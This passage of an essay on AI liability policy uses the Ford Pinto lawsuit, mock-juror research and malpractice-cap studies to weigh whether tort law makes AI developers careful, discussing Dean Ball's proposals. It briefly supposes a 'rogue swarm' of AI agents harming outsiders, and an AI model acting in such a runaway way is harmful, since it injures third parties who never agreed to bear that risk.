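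Schwartz did not clear Ford, because the company had turned down inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's fuel system, partly because of their cost, and the car did worse than average in rear-end fires. But the Pinto's overall safety record was ordinary for a small car. The regulator counted 27 deaths in such fires, whereas the magazine *Mother Jones* had estimated at least 500.

The lawsuit that made the Pinto notorious followed a 1972 crash on a California freeway. A car hit a stalled Pinto from behind, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the result in 1981.

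That cut made the award a much weaker deterrent. At an assumed $10 a car, fixing 1.5 million cars would have cost Ford $15 million. The original verdict was more than eight times that amount, but the reduced judgment totaled only $6 million, so Ford would have needed to expect at least three such judgments for the repair to save it money.

Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars four months after the verdict. But the month before the recall, the federal regulator had made an initial finding that the fuel tanks were defective, and *Mother Jones* had published its accusations the previous summer. It is therefore hard to tell how much the verdict contributed to the recall, and the same difficulty arises in explaining OpenAI's parental controls.

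The case also helps explain why outsiders are unlikely to find a memo like this at an AI company. Learned Hand's formula calls for this kind of comparison, but jurors may punish a firm that made one in writing. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to award more against a company that had done such an analysis, even if the company had put a high value on life. A sensible lawyer would advise a developer not to put its own comparison in writing.

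### Does liability make firms careful at all?

Dean Ball, who proposed the safe harbour for certified developers, writes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that both the evidence and the theory suggest liability "only weakly incentivizes companies" to guard against catastrophes. He argues that the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend to put them aside instead of paying for precautions. If he is right, the inequality overstates what liability achieves, because it assumes that managers account for every half percentage point of risk.

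Ball also warns that tort liability could halt the software industry's dynamism. The two claims are compatible because they concern different harms. A company that sells an AI agent to millions of businesses could face a constant stream of moderate claims, which it would have to budget for, whereas one enormous claim that may never come is easier to ignore. Ball quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who expects that "the real problem will be in the courts" before an AI "takeoff" (a very rapid rise in capability) becomes a real problem.

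For everyday harms, Ball would like AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and their customers. A reader commented on the essay that this misses the main question, which is what a careless developer owes a stranger who never signed a contract with it. Ball's sketch does allow contracts to compensate third parties, but a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to people outside the negotiation, and most victims of a rogue swarm would be outside it. Mowshowitz takes the middle position that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

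The best evidence that liability makes people careful comes from medicine, where researchers can compare states that changed their laws with states that did not. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages. An earlier study by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found that caps had little effect on the quality of care, but care improved in states where the law began holding doctors to a higher, national standard.

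Both studies concern the kind of harm that OpenAI has already acted on. Hospitals see thousands of similar injuries a year and can learn which precautions reduce claims, while a frontier developer would have no such record before its first $100 billion accident. The second study suggests that a clear legal standard may do more to encourage care than a larger award. For AI, courts or legislatures would have to specify which tests a careful developer must run, though that would not settle how long the developer should wait for the results.
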